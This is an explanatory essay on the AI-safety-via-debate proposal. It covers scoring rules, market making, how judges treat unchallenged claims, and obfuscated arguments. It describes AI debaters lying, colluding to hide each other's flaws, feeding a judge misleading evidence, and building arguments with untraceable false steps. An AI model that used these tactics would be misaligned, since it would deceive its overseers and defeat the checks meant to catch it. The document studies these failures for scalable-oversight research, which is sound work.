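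Demski suggested that the first AI might not make its slick reply, because the second AI could refute that too, and the first would lose two more points. But this depends on the debaters already being honest enough for lies to be risky. Shah asked what justified that assumption, and Demski's only answer was that arguments for debate usually try to establish something like it.

Demski thought zero-sum scoring had its own weakness. A debater could be honest whenever possible but lie when it would otherwise have to concede. Against perfect opponents, it would score no worse than an honest debater, so honesty could be at most a weak equilibrium and training would not discourage the lying. If opponents sometimes missed a lie, this debater would score better than an honest one, and training would reinforce the lying.

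### If every argument has a defeater

The disagreement between Shah and Demski depended on how often false defeaters exist. In Shah's worst case, where every good argument has a false defeater, no rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. For any honest strategy, there should be another strategy that is at least sometimes dishonest and earns the same score.

Honesty can still be one equilibrium among several, as it is under Demski's rules, but the rules don't make training any more likely to reach that one. Shah suspected that either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or both would keep producing defeaters until the debate stopped, with the last speaker winning.

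This argument left Demski with little reason for the penalty of 2, which was meant to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. If false defeaters are always available, so that a debater could argue forever, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one even with the penalty. If they are merely harder to find during training, as Demski preferred to assume, a dishonest debater should run out of them anyway, so the penalty is probably unnecessary. Demski concluded that the situation "would have to be pretty weird for -2/+1 to be useful". In a later note, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* concedes that it gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring.

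### Why zero-sum scoring may be enough

Shah's case for zero-sum scoring starts from an honest first debater who gives a good answer. The opponent can attack it only with a false defeater. Because that is a bad argument, it has a good defeater, which the first debater finds and uses. The opponent may reply with another false defeater, and the first debater answers that as well. If such chains always end, and the longest is shorter than the debate, the opponent eventually has no convincing reply left and the honest debater wins.

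A dishonest first debater would lose to an honest opponent for the same reason. So even without a special penalty, the first debater can be sure of winning only by being honest. The second debater, which would otherwise lose, may still say whatever gives it a chance. Shah didn't see this as a problem, because people can use the first debater's answer and ignore the second's. If both debaters state their answers at the same time, Shah expected both to be honest.

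Random stopping fits this argument badly because the debate may stop immediately after a false defeater, even if the opponent has only one. At p = 10%, this happens one time in ten. A fixed limit longer than any chain removes this risk, as does letting debates run until one side has nothing to add.

If some chains end in time and others never end, honesty usually wins, but on some questions a dishonest strategy does just as well. Demski accepted that honesty would be the only equilibrium if chains always ended in time, but was still reluctant to assume that they do.

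Stronger guarantees are available for questions that split into checkable parts. Li and colleagues designed a win-or-lose debate in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob can then dispute one of them, or win by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors in them. An honest Alice can always win if her claim is correct, and an honest Bob is overwhelmingly likely to win if it is wrong. The design relies on factored cognition, which Demski was trying to avoid.

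### When the truth has more arguments

In Shah's worst case, good and bad arguments are equally available. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, studied what a judge can do when both sides always have arguments to make but one side has more to choose from. They imagine a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, must each submit four historical examples. The politician can check the examples, and an economist loses at once if any of theirs doesn't support their side.

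Suppose there are 40 relevant increases, of which 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. Both can easily find four examples, so the politician learns nothing when they do. But the politician can announce in advance an arbitrary preference unrelated to wages, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to satisfy it because they have more to choose from, so satisfying it is evidence of having more examples.

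A more systematic rule is to publish a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and choose the economist who submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with more evidence can make 35,960 sets and the other only 70. The one with less evidence wins only if one of those 70 ranks highest among all 36,030, which happens about 0.2% of the time. In general, as the ratio between the two sides' options grows, the error shrinks in proportion. If the debaters can see each other's options, a more elaborate rule makes the error shrink faster than any fixed power of that ratio.

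Heckett and Conitzer give some formal support to Demski's hope that true defeaters only need to be easier to find. A judge can exploit a difference in how many arguments each side has, even when both sides always have at least one. But the economists can only select evidence, not invent it. If debaters can make up false arguments that the judge cannot check, the liar may have more options, and the same rule would favour the liar. The judge also needs to know in advance roughly which arguments each side could have. Even then, determining whether there is a rule that never chooses the wrong side is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases.

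### Kovarik's case for zero-sum scoring

Vojtech Kovarik, another AI safety researcher, had also described debate as a way to expose hidden flaws in answers and arguments. But Kovarik concluded that the scoring must be zero-sum, because any other scoring may reward debaters for not pointing out each other's flaws.

Kovarik imagined a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but there is a 10% chance that it would confuse the judge. Suppose this means a rise from 50% to 55% when the judge isn't confused. If confusion leads to a draw, which counts as half a win, then the debater's expected score from speaking is 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 50% = 54.5%, and the debater should speak. Now suppose developers try to encourage clear debates by making both sides lose when the judge is confused. The expected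 score from speaking falls to 0.9 × 55% = 49.5%, which is less than the 50% from staying quiet, so the debater should stay quiet.

Kovarik expected the same conflict whenever the debaters' total reward can vary, because pointing out flaws may reduce the total they share. Kovarik suggested testing a proposed rule by imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever humans.

Demski's rules do badly on this test. Every convincing defeater gives one debater a point and takes two from the other, so the pair loses a net point. Greedy debaters who could make a deal would agree never to object. Demski acknowledged the problem and compared the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by harming the other but both are better off if neither does. A debater who does not trust its opponent may also resign early to avoid losing more points.

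Developers would find this hard to notice, because in the honest equilibrium the first debater gives a good answer and the second concedes immediately, and debaters who have agreed to spare each other behave the same way. Short debates also give debaters little of the practice with objections and replies that they need to expose lies.

### Training on one step at a time

Demski's answer to Kovarik relies on how developers would train the debaters. Because the judge rules on every statement, training can reward each statement separately, using only the verdicts on that statement and the next one. This method, called myopic training, teaches a debater to respond well to the current state of the debate without planning many moves ahead. A deal to spare each other requires each debater to give up a point now in return for being spared later, and a myopic debater ignores what happens later. In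 the comments, Demski argued that people who talk of collusion are treating the training process too much like a person. In a prisoner's dilemma, myopic training would produce players who defect.

Demski recognised that a system might still learn to plan ahead in pursuit of its own goals, and thought this would need a more general solution. Myopic training also doesn't fix the problem in the lottery example. The honest AI there keeps quiet to avoid the two-point penalty for the very next statement, and that penalty is part of its reward even under myopic training.

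Zero-sum scoring doesn't entirely rule out cooperation either. One reply to Kovarik was that two AI systems with exactly opposite goals may still work together if they disagree about the facts. Kovarik agreed, giving the example of an object that one person thinks is chocolate and their enemy thinks is poison. Both are happy for the first person to eat it. Kovarik expected this to be rare when the debaters are copies of the same system.

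Demski saw another advantage in rules that allow both debaters to be honest. Suppose developers could look inside an AI system and detect when it was working out how to deceive them. They would want to penalise deception wherever they found it. In a standard debate, the second debater is supposed to invent a plausible lie when the first gives the best answer, so the penalty might prevent training from making progress. Under Demski's rules, the second debater could concede instead. But this advantage disappears if each side has to give at least one answer before conceding, which developers might want so that people always have two answers to compare.

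*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) supports both sides of the argument about zero-sum scoring. It considers AI systems that compete to predict the results of possible actions, and a person who uses their predictions to choose one. It proves that any scoring rule that treats the predictors alike and gives them a certain kind of incentive for honesty must be zero-sum. Honest incentives are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. However, a prediction about an action can be checked once someone takes that action, whereas a debate may concern a question whose answer nobody ever learns.

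*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) blames competition for some of debate's failures. In competitive debates, dishonest debaters misrepresented the requirements of the task or misled the judge with an overconfident tone. The proposed alternative rewards both debaters for information that reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, Y. In symbols, the reward for a message m is

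```
I(Y; m | question, earlier messages)
```

where I measures how much the message tells someone about Y beyond what they already know from the question and the debate so far. This reward removes any reason to hide a flaw. But calculating it requires knowing how the message relates to the correct answer, and a judge who knew that would hardly need a debate. If the judge's opinion has to stand in for Y, the debaters share an interest in whatever makes the judge feel certain.

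### Market making

Demski mentioned another design that suits myopic training. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two debaters with a predictor and a trader. The predictor estimates what the human judge will believe at the end of the discussion. The trader then gives an argument meant to change this estimate as much as possible, in either direction. They repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing. Training penalises the predictor for differences between its estimates and the judge's final belief, and rewards the trader at each step for the size of the change. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the trader.

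Suppose the question is whether to buy a kitten, and the predictor first estimates a 70% chance that the judge will say yes. The trader brings up the possible move, the estimate falls to 30%, and the trader scores 0.4. The trader then says that Sally would take the kitten, the estimate rises to 80%, and the trader scores another 0.5. Nothing else changes the estimate, and the judge ends up 80% in favour. Hubinger hopes that after many discussions like this, the predictor will learn that the worry about moving has a good answer. It would then estimate 80% from the start and stay there when the trader brings up the move, so the trader would no longer score anything for the false defeater.

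The name comes from a comparison with prediction markets. If a share that pays $1 when a claim turns out to be true sells for 40 cents, someone who can raise the claim's probability to 70% can buy shares first, then act, and make an average profit of 30 cents per share. If the price is stable, nobody can find an action that would move the probability far from it. In Hubinger's version, the actions are arguments and the claim is about what the judge will believe. A stable estimate should then reflect what the judge would think after hearing every argument that could change their mind. Hubinger extended the method from yes-or-no questions to open ones by having the predictor estimate how likely the judge is to give each possible answer.

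The trader must be myopic for this to work. Suppose all the evidence would move the estimate from 50% to 20%, which is worth 0.3 to the trader. A trader that planned ahead could first reveal only the misleading half and push the estimate up to 80%. It could then reveal the rest, bring the estimate down to 20%, and collect 0.9 in total. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes one's mind, and Paul Christiano had rejected the idea because the liar could sell the truth in tiny pieces. Hubinger replied that most safety proposals need some form of myopia anyway. Detecting whether a system plans beyond the current step at all should also be easier than checking that its plans never extend beyond the current debate.

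Hubinger added cross-examination to discourage lies. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the trader that produced it, which the trader can later question or inspect. Exposing an earlier lie would change the estimate and so earn the trader a reward. Hubinger accepted that in market making, as in debate, the judge may still find false arguments more convincing than true ones. The predictor would then learn to forecast the judge's mistaken belief accurately.

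Shah raised a related difficulty in the comments. If the trader can always say something to change the judge's answer, even when that answer is true, there may be no stable estimate for the predictor to learn. This is the same as the worst case for debate, except that no one is competing for the last word.

Rewarding the trader for changing the judge's mind can also reward useless information. Shah imagined a judge who has to say how many of a huge number of flipped coins came up heads. The judge can look at only one coin at a time and assumes that half of the hidden coins are heads. At each step, the trader reveals a random coin, which moves the judge's answer up or down by half a coin and earns the trader a reward, although the judge learns almost nothing about the total. If the predictor gave the correct total at the start and stuck to it, the trader would earn nothing, so training gives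 the trader no reason to help the predictor find that total.

Market making may also handle fewer questions than debate. In the adding example, a debate judge can trust the total for half the list if the opponent does not dispute it. Shah pointed out that the judge in market making does not have this reason to believe the trader, and would have to hear about every number. Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor's own estimates for the two halves. Shah doubted that the judge could safely rely on these estimates, since they might be wrong and even support one another in a circle.

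### Tests of market making

Nobody appears to have trained a predictor and a trader the way Hubinger described. Holmes built a small working example for an AI alignment course in 2024 (*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*). It showed that freely available language models could play both parts, but Holmes did not implement the training or claim to have tested whether the method works.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that relies on instructions alone. Two copies of the same model acted as predictor and trader. The predictor gave a claim, its reasons and a probability, and the trader wrote an argument intended to change that probability as much as possible. They continued until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another or the predictor had given ten judgements. The questions covered common misconceptions,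 everyday reasoning and ethics. Gho and colleagues compared the predictor's last answer with its first.

The results varied greatly between models. Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen models, depending on the question set. For GPT models, the average change ranged from a 1-point fall to a 2.7-point rise, and two of the five GPT models became less accurate on four of the five question sets. Llama models gained an average of 5 points on questions about common misconceptions, mostly because one model gained 17. Gho and colleagues also found market making up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own baseline.

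This experiment provides little evidence about Hubinger's incentives, because neither model received any reward. There was also no separate judge, so the predictor was revising its own opinion rather than forecasting a judge's. Some of the improvement may have come just from answering the same question several times. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both models took part in good faith. They left deceptive traders, which the scoring rule is meant to handle, for later work.

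A suitable measure for such a test already exists. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, ask how much better an AI system scores by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. Their measure is

```
log(judge's probability for the true answer when the AI argues for it)
− log(judge's probability for the false answer when the AI argues for it)
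```

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the natural logs of these probabilities differ by about 0.29, and the AI scores higher by being honest. A judge can be accurate without creating this incentive. A judge who believes whatever an AI says will be right most of the time if today's models mostly tell the truth, but the AI would score just as well by lying.

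Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models instructed to argue for each answer. Debate rewarded honesty more than any other method they tested. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer, did worse than rewarding the AI for agreeing with what the judge already believed. Neither adding more rounds of debate nor having the debaters speak at the same time made a significant difference. Sudhir and colleagues listed market making as an alternative to debate but did not test it.

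## What may the judge assume about claims nobody has challenged?

Every scoring rule rewards debaters based on the judge's decision, so their honesty also depends on how the judge decides. In the adding example, the judge accepted four of the seven sums unchecked because Bob had not disputed them. Trusting unchallenged claims lets a judge settle much harder questions, but is safe only if someone would have challenged the false ones.

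In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Demski looked for instructions to the judge that would justify trusting unchallenged claims. The instructions would have to make honesty the best strategy for fully trained debaters and also help poor debaters improve. A real person would have to be able to follow them throughout training, both when the debaters are bad and when they are good.

### Three simple instructions

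The most natural instruction is to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true. Early in training, the debaters learn very little from this. If Alice says that the first four numbers add up to 18 and Bob denies it, the judge has no reason to believe either of them, because untrained debaters often get such things wrong. Splitting the list therefore doesn't help Alice win, so she doesn't learn to do it. Catching Bob in a lie may not help her either. The lie shows that Bob is unreliable, but if Alice is just as unreliable, the judge still learns little about the total.

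The instruction also fails once the debaters become honest. A judge who still distrusts them sees a few verified sums and many unverified ones, and cannot work out the total. But if the judge trusts them and Alice answers first, the judge expects her to have given the true answer and dismisses Bob's objections as probable lies. Even a proven mistake by Alice may look like a slip that doesn't affect her answer, so she has little incentive to be honest. Demski thought that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but wanted to see an argument for it.

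Another possible instruction, based on school debating, is to let every claim stand unless the other side refutes it, and every refutation stand unless the other side refutes that. Demski quickly rejected this rule because it rewards whoever speaks last.

Demski's third candidate was that the first debater to say something false loses. The judge must recognise the falsehood, perhaps with the opponent's help, and if neither debater is caught, the judge votes for what seems true. Demski liked this at first, then wrote a mock debate that shows how it fails. One AI says that a list adds up to 92 and gives no reasons. The other says 91, because the two halves come to 50 and 41. The first AI wins by calling this a lie, refusing to say where the lie is, and reminding the judge that the first speaker is usually right. The rule doesn't penalise the first AI for giving no reasons, and the second AI's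 reasons only add statements that the judge might find false.

### Trust that depends on the time left

Paul Christiano, who helped to propose debate in 2018, answered Demski the next day. On Christiano's rule, how much the judge trusts a claim depends on how much of the debate was left when the opponent let it pass:

```
No rounds left:       make a best guess from what the debaters said.

N + 1 rounds left,    give the best answer, assuming that each debater
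no challenge:         could have defended every statement they made
                      in a debate of N rounds.
```

Suppose Alice says that the last four numbers add up to 21. If the debate ends there, the judge has only her word for it. If there is time for two challenges, Bob could dispute the total and then the sum of one of the pairs that make it up, leaving two numbers that the judge can add. His silence is then good evidence that 21 is right. If there is time for only one challenge, Alice would have to give the sums of the two pairs, but the judge would have to take those on trust, so Bob's silence is weaker evidence.

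Christiano referred Demski to *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's research in late 2019, for what happens after a challenge. Under the rules in use then, if the debaters disagreed about a subclaim, they started a new debate about it with one round fewer, and the judge decided on that debate alone. Christiano said the team was working on a version in which the debaters return to the original question afterwards. A debater who had made an indefensible claim about that question would then still be penalized for it.

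Christiano's rule deals with the silent AI in Demski's mock debate. A debater who gives reasons beats one who neither gives reasons nor challenges the opponent's. The reasons may be false at first, but opponents will learn to challenge them. The rule also makes endless or circular arguments less attractive. If Alice supports X with Y and Z just before the debate ends, the judge should believe X only as far as Y and Z are believable on their own. A debater who admits to only suspecting X should then do better than one who claims to be certain of it.

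Demski asked why the debaters should know how long the debate will last, since they could save their worst claims for the end. Demski would have preferred debates to end at random, as in the scoring rules of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Christiano agreed that debate did not seem to work that way. Under Christiano's rule, the judge already gives late claims little credit, which requires knowing how much time is left.

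Christiano did not claim to have shown that the judge's trust in unchallenged claims is justified. Early in training it isn't, because debaters miss errors they could have challenged. Even at the end of training, the judge can infer from silence only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. Christiano called it an open research question how much a judge can conclude from the fact that a claim would survive N more rounds. The hope was to build up from short debates to long ones, with stronger conclusions at each step. OpenAI told its judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable, and Christiano did not think the vagueness of this instruction was holding the experiments back.

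Other suggestions dealt with the judge's bias towards the first speaker. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, proposed asking only yes-or-no questions and assigning each debater a side, so that the order of speaking gives no hint about who is right. Demski thought this solved most of that problem. But the best answer to a complicated question is often "it depends" or "the question rests on a mistake", and neither debater would be assigned to say so. The debaters could instead choose their answers at the same time, but two copies of one system will often choose the same answer, leaving nothing to debate. Shah suggested discarding those cases and drawing new answers.

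### Short proofs and enormous trees

Computer scientists classify questions by the kind of judge that could settle them. Suppose a salesman has to visit 19 cities and return home, and wants to know whether any route is shorter than 5,000 km. There are about 121 quadrillion possible orders, so finding a short route may be very hard. But if someone shows him a route of 4,900 km, he can check it by adding 20 distances. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a proof short enough to check quickly.

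Suppose the salesman wants to know how many routes are shorter than 5,000 km. Showing even a thousand routes does not answer this. A computer could try every route and keep a running count, which takes little memory but an enormous amount of time. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and, as far as anyone knows, much more.

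A debate can settle the count if the judge trusts unchallenged claims. Alice gives a total and divides it into 19 subtotals, one for each city the salesman could visit first. The judge checks that they add up to the total. Bob picks a subtotal to dispute, Alice divides it according to the second city, and they continue this way, as in the adding example. After 18 divisions only one route is left, and the judge adds up its distances. The judge has then seen 189 subtotals and one route out of 121 quadrillion, and accepts the other subtotals because Bob didn't dispute them.

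Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to compare debate with PSPACE. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and decides whether Alice has won. With perfect debaters, she wins if

```
there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ ...
such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) = yes
```

where x₁ and x₃ are her statements and x₂ is Bob's. Each extra statement lets the same judge settle a wider class of questions:

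| Statements the judge hears | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| None | P: those the judge can answer alone |
| One, from Alice | NP: those with a short, checkable proof |
| Two, one from each side | Those where Alice's proof must survive any single reply |
| A number that grows with the size of the question | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge for whom perfect play gives the right answer. They offered the comparison only as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every such problem, but they took it as a sign that human supervision need not limit what an AI system can safely do. However, the theorem lets us choose a judge who suits the problem and never makes a mistake, while developers have to use the human judges available.

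### A judge who weighs each claim on its merits

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski claims only that debate could settle questions like those in NP, such as whether a short route exists. One statement is not enough to settle even that question if the judge approves any route described as "democratic". The first AI can win by offering a 6,200 km route and calling it democratic, unless a second AI points out that the route is too long and the word is irrelevant, so that the judge goes back and adds up the distances.

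Longer debates let a reliable judge answer harder questions in the 2018 proposal, but in Demski's version the extra statements only help an unreliable judge do as well as a careful one. The judge must still check the opening answer, so that answer needs an explanation short enough to check. Demski's judge could accept the 4,900 km route, but not a claim that exactly 4,212 routes are shorter than 5,000 km.

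Shah objected that one statement might be enough for NP if the judge could say "I don't know" when a proof was unconvincing. Demski replied that an unopposed AI would find the most convincing argument, whether or not it was true. Shah's suggestion works if the judge can tell when a proof has failed, but Demski assumed that people often can't.

Demski did not rule out the stronger reading, since a judge might be right to believe claims about huge calculations once both debaters are honest. But the judge would have to assume that at least one debater was honest from the start of training, when often neither is. Demski wanted a judge who could give an honest opinion throughout training.

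Kosoy thought debate could be useful without the stronger reading, because an AI system might find answers that people could fully understand but would take far too long to find themselves. Demski was much more comfortable with this version, while Christiano mostly cared about the ambitious one.

### Surviving one reply or a whole debate

Demski later explained the disagreement by distinguishing two meanings of "honest". A statement is a-honest if no a-honest reply would immediately make the judge stop believing it. It is b-honest if the judge would still believe it after a full debate made up of b-honest statements.

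If Alice says her route is 4,900 km long but has left out a detour, Bob can refute her by pointing to the detour. The judge therefore has good reason to believe a claim like this when a well-trained Bob says nothing. Bob could also refute a false claim that no shorter route exists in a single reply, by producing one, although no short proof is known that would establish such a claim in general. If Alice gives a false count of short routes, Bob can say that one of the subtotals is wrong, but the judge has no more reason to believe him than Alice. To expose the error, they would have to argue over smaller and smaller subtotals until they reached a single route. A judge who expects debaters to be a-honest but not b-honest would therefore believe Alice about the length of her route but not about the count.

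Demski expected a-honesty to be easier to train. If one reply can expose a lie, opponents will soon learn to make that reply, and opening statements will become more honest. The first replies should then improve in the same way, and then the replies to those. B-honesty is harder to start training because the judge can trust a count only if the rest of the debate would have exposed a false one, which requires debaters who already know how to trace an error down the tree. Before they learn this, Alice can keep moving the contradiction deeper until time runs out. The judge then has no reason to trust either debater, so training does little to teach them to trace errors. On Demski's account, this is why designers tell the judge to assume that one debater is honest. Demski admitted having no training procedure that would reliably produce a-honesty either.

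A member of the OpenAI team partly answered the worry about endless arguments. An answer whose supporting tree ends within the debate will beat every answer whose tree does not. The worry then applies only to questions where no answer has a short enough tree.

### The cost of withholding trust

Beth Barnes, one of the main researchers on the OpenAI project, thought Demski was giving up too much. If a judge may not rely on the lower claims in a tree when assessing the higher ones, a debate can only reveal that some answers are bad. Developers would then need an exponential number of debates to find a good answer to a question whose full explanation is exponentially large.

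Barnes argued that distrusting unchallenged claims makes sense only if a fair share of claims are false. If false claims were rare, honest replies would expose them, training would discourage them, and the judge could soon begin to trust the rest. But if false claims are common, almost every large tree of claims contains one. Even a low error rate can have this effect. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, and if each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all of them will be right only about once in 29,000 attempts. Barnes asked whether Demski saw debate only as a way to discover that a system is bad.

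Demski replied that debate could still encourage good answers to questions with short explanations, but saw no similar argument for questions whose explanations are exponentially large. Demski also did not see why developers would need to repeat debates, since well-trained debaters should give the best answer the first time. This reply answers Barnes's objection for the salesman's route, where the judge can check everything that matters, but not for the count.

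Demski had also recalled a comment in which Barnes herself said that the judge should not trust claims by default. Barnes saw no conflict, because a judge who assumes that one debater is honest still doesn't know whom to believe when they disagree, but can believe an answer that both accept. Christiano's rule relies on the same inference from silence, which fails if both debaters miss an error or prefer not to mention it.

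Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse what a reviewer can achieve without such trust. A person questions a single AI system and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out. In their example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. The limit holds whatever the system says, as long as each check has a known chance of exposing a flaw.

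Checking claims without an opponent's help can take a lot of work. If a schedule has 1,000 requirements and only one conflict, a reviewer must check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. An opponent who knew where the conflict was could point to it, and the reviewer would need only one check. More checks also give the reviewer more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. With a 1% error rate per check, a reviewer making 100 checks would wrongly reject a perfect schedule 63% of the time.

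### Raising the judge's power in stages

Demski's proposal for reaching harder questions was to give the judge help from debaters who had already finished training. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the judge could start smaller debates to help decide the main one. Barnes objected that this was the same as trusting the lower claims in the tree. Demski agreed that it would raise similar problems if the helpers were still in training, and suggested the following order:

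1. Train debaters with an unaided judge until there is good reason to think they are a-honest.
2. Freeze them, so that further training cannot change them.
3. Let the judge consult the frozen debaters while training new ones on harder questions.
4. When the new debaters are honest by this higher standard, freeze them as well, and repeat.

If the judge can add two numbers, the first debaters could learn to give honest totals for lists of four, because a single reply about one pair would expose a false total. The judge could then ask frozen copies of these debaters for totals of four numbers while new debaters train on lists of eight. If each stage doubles the length of the list, the ninth stage reaches 1,024 numbers.

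At each stage, the judge relies on systems that developers have had a chance to test, rather than on claims from debaters who are still learning. One reply should still be enough to expose a lie at the new level, because the judge can now check more. Demski thought repeating the process should eventually solve the same large problems that b-honesty is meant to.

The new debaters may stop being honest for a while as they learn to exploit the judge's new abilities, so developers would have to decide when each generation had settled back into honesty. Mistakes could also accumulate. If the frozen debaters sometimes get totals of four wrong, the judge will reward the next generation for agreeing with those wrong totals. The method needs questions that divide into parts the previous generation can answer, so it brings back factored cognition for the harder questions. Demski's argument about explainable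 flaws supports the first stage without relying on factored cognition.

### A judge who learns only from what the debaters reveal

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which the judge draws no conclusions from silence. In the model, the world is a list of facts, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question has a true answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know all the facts each state an answer at the same time, then take turns revealing one fact each for N rounds. Lying about a fact doesn't help a debater, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge can check one fact.

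The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the facts and updates them correctly after each revelation. But the judge treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. If b is the judge's final estimate, Alice's score is

```
|b − Bob's answer| − |b − Alice's answer|
```

and Bob's score is the negative of this, so each debater wants to be closer to the judge's estimate than the other. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if debaters who play perfectly always give the true answer. When the answer may be wrong by at most ε, the debate is ε-truth-promoting.

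They first show that a debate of N rounds is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N facts. Either debater could then reveal every relevant fact without help, so neither gains by answering falsely. If the answer depends on one more fact, the guarantee no longer holds. The error can then be as high as 1, the largest possible, and for some questions it averages one half.

Suppose the debate is about how likely a bridge is to be safe. The bridge is safe if all ten of its bolts are sound and unsafe otherwise. All ten are sound, so the correct answer is 100%. The judge starts by giving each bolt a 50% chance of being sound, and each debater can reveal five facts. Alice reveals that five of the bolts are sound. Bob reveals only irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the paint and the height of the railings. The judge now gives the bridge a 1 in 32 chance of being safe, which is the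 chance that the five unexamined bolts are all sound. Perfect debaters foresee this, so both answer about 3%, and they agree on an answer that is far too low.

A judge who asked why Bob was talking about paint would do better. If any bolt were loose, Bob would have shown it, so his silence about the bolts is strong evidence that the bridge is safe. Alice could also claim outright that all ten bolts are sound and challenge Bob to name one that isn't. One check would then settle the matter. The model doesn't allow such claims. Kovařík and Carey considered this an important limitation, because they thought broad claims, which commit a debater to something the opponent can test, were probably critical to debate's success. In their example, two debaters argue about a picture, and the judge can inspect only one pixel of it. One says a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says it's the collar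 of a white cat. They make more and more specific claims until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which the judge then inspects.

Kovařík and Carey also found a warning sign that developers could look for. In some debates the judge's final estimate depends on who speaks last. If it would be 0.2 with one order and 0.8 with the other, any answer in between is a perfectly good strategy, and at least one of those answers must be 0.3 or more from the truth. A large change therefore shows that the debate is unreliable. But a debate can also be unreliable when the order makes no difference, as in the bridge debate, where the judge would reach the same wrong estimate either way.

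The model gives better results when each fact counts separately for or against a claim. The effects on the odds then multiply, and each debater reveals their strongest evidence first. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Alice, who is right, has 20 facts that each double the odds in her favour, and Bob has three that each cut them to an eighth. After three rounds, the odds are 64 to 1 against Alice. Bob then has only irrelevant facts left, and after 20 rounds the odds are 2,048 to 1 in her favour. A judge who decided after three rounds would be wrong only because the debate ended too early. Since the strongest facts come first, a debater's next fact can't be stronger than their last one. The judge can therefore tell when more rounds might still change the result.

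Short debates can also come close to the truth if later facts matter less and less. Kovařík and Carey considered a case in which each fact can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and each statement reveals one binary digit of a fact. If the answers in any two possible worlds differ by at most L, the error after N rounds is no more than

```
L / 2^⌊√N⌋
```

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. After 25 rounds, the error is at most about 3% of L, and after 100 rounds it is below 0.1%. To use this guarantee, the judge has to know in advance which facts matter most and how quickly the importance of the others declines.

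## What if a flaw exists but neither debater can find it?

Kovařík and Carey's debaters know every fact, and the debaters in the adding example can do every sum, so the honest ones can point directly to an opponent's error. Real debaters have limited time and computing power, so one may be sure that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Researchers call an argument that exploits this limitation an obfuscated argument.

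### The physics debates

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how the problem came up when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question, so they were unlikely to work out the answers alone.

Dishonest debaters had many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. A debater could use a vague word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so the researchers had a teammate who had seen only the start of the debate explain what the word meant. A debater could also keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could assess. To prevent this, the researchers made debaters give up points to choose where the debate went next. But they found no rule against long arguments containing a few wrong steps that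 neither side could locate. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob knows she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice argues that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could use that to factor the number. So he guesses, and Alice divides the range he picked in the same way. If only one half is false each time, Bob's chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. After one wrong guess, the debate is about a range that has no factors, and Alice wins. Questioning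 her more closely wouldn't help, because she doesn't know where the factors are either.

Some simple logic shows how Alice could do this with any false claim F. She picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle, such as "the number of grains of sand on this beach is even", and asserts two things:

```
(1)  A
(2)  if A, then F
```

Together these imply F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the number of grains is odd, (1) is false, and if it is even, (2) is false. Alice then defends (1) by picking another unsettled statement B:

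```
(1.1)  if B, then A
(1.2)  if (1.1), then A
```

She defends (2) in the same way. Exactly one of the resulting four statements is false. If A and B each had a 50% chance of being true, nobody has a reason to suspect one statement more than another. After ten rounds, Alice has 1,024 statements, one of which is false.

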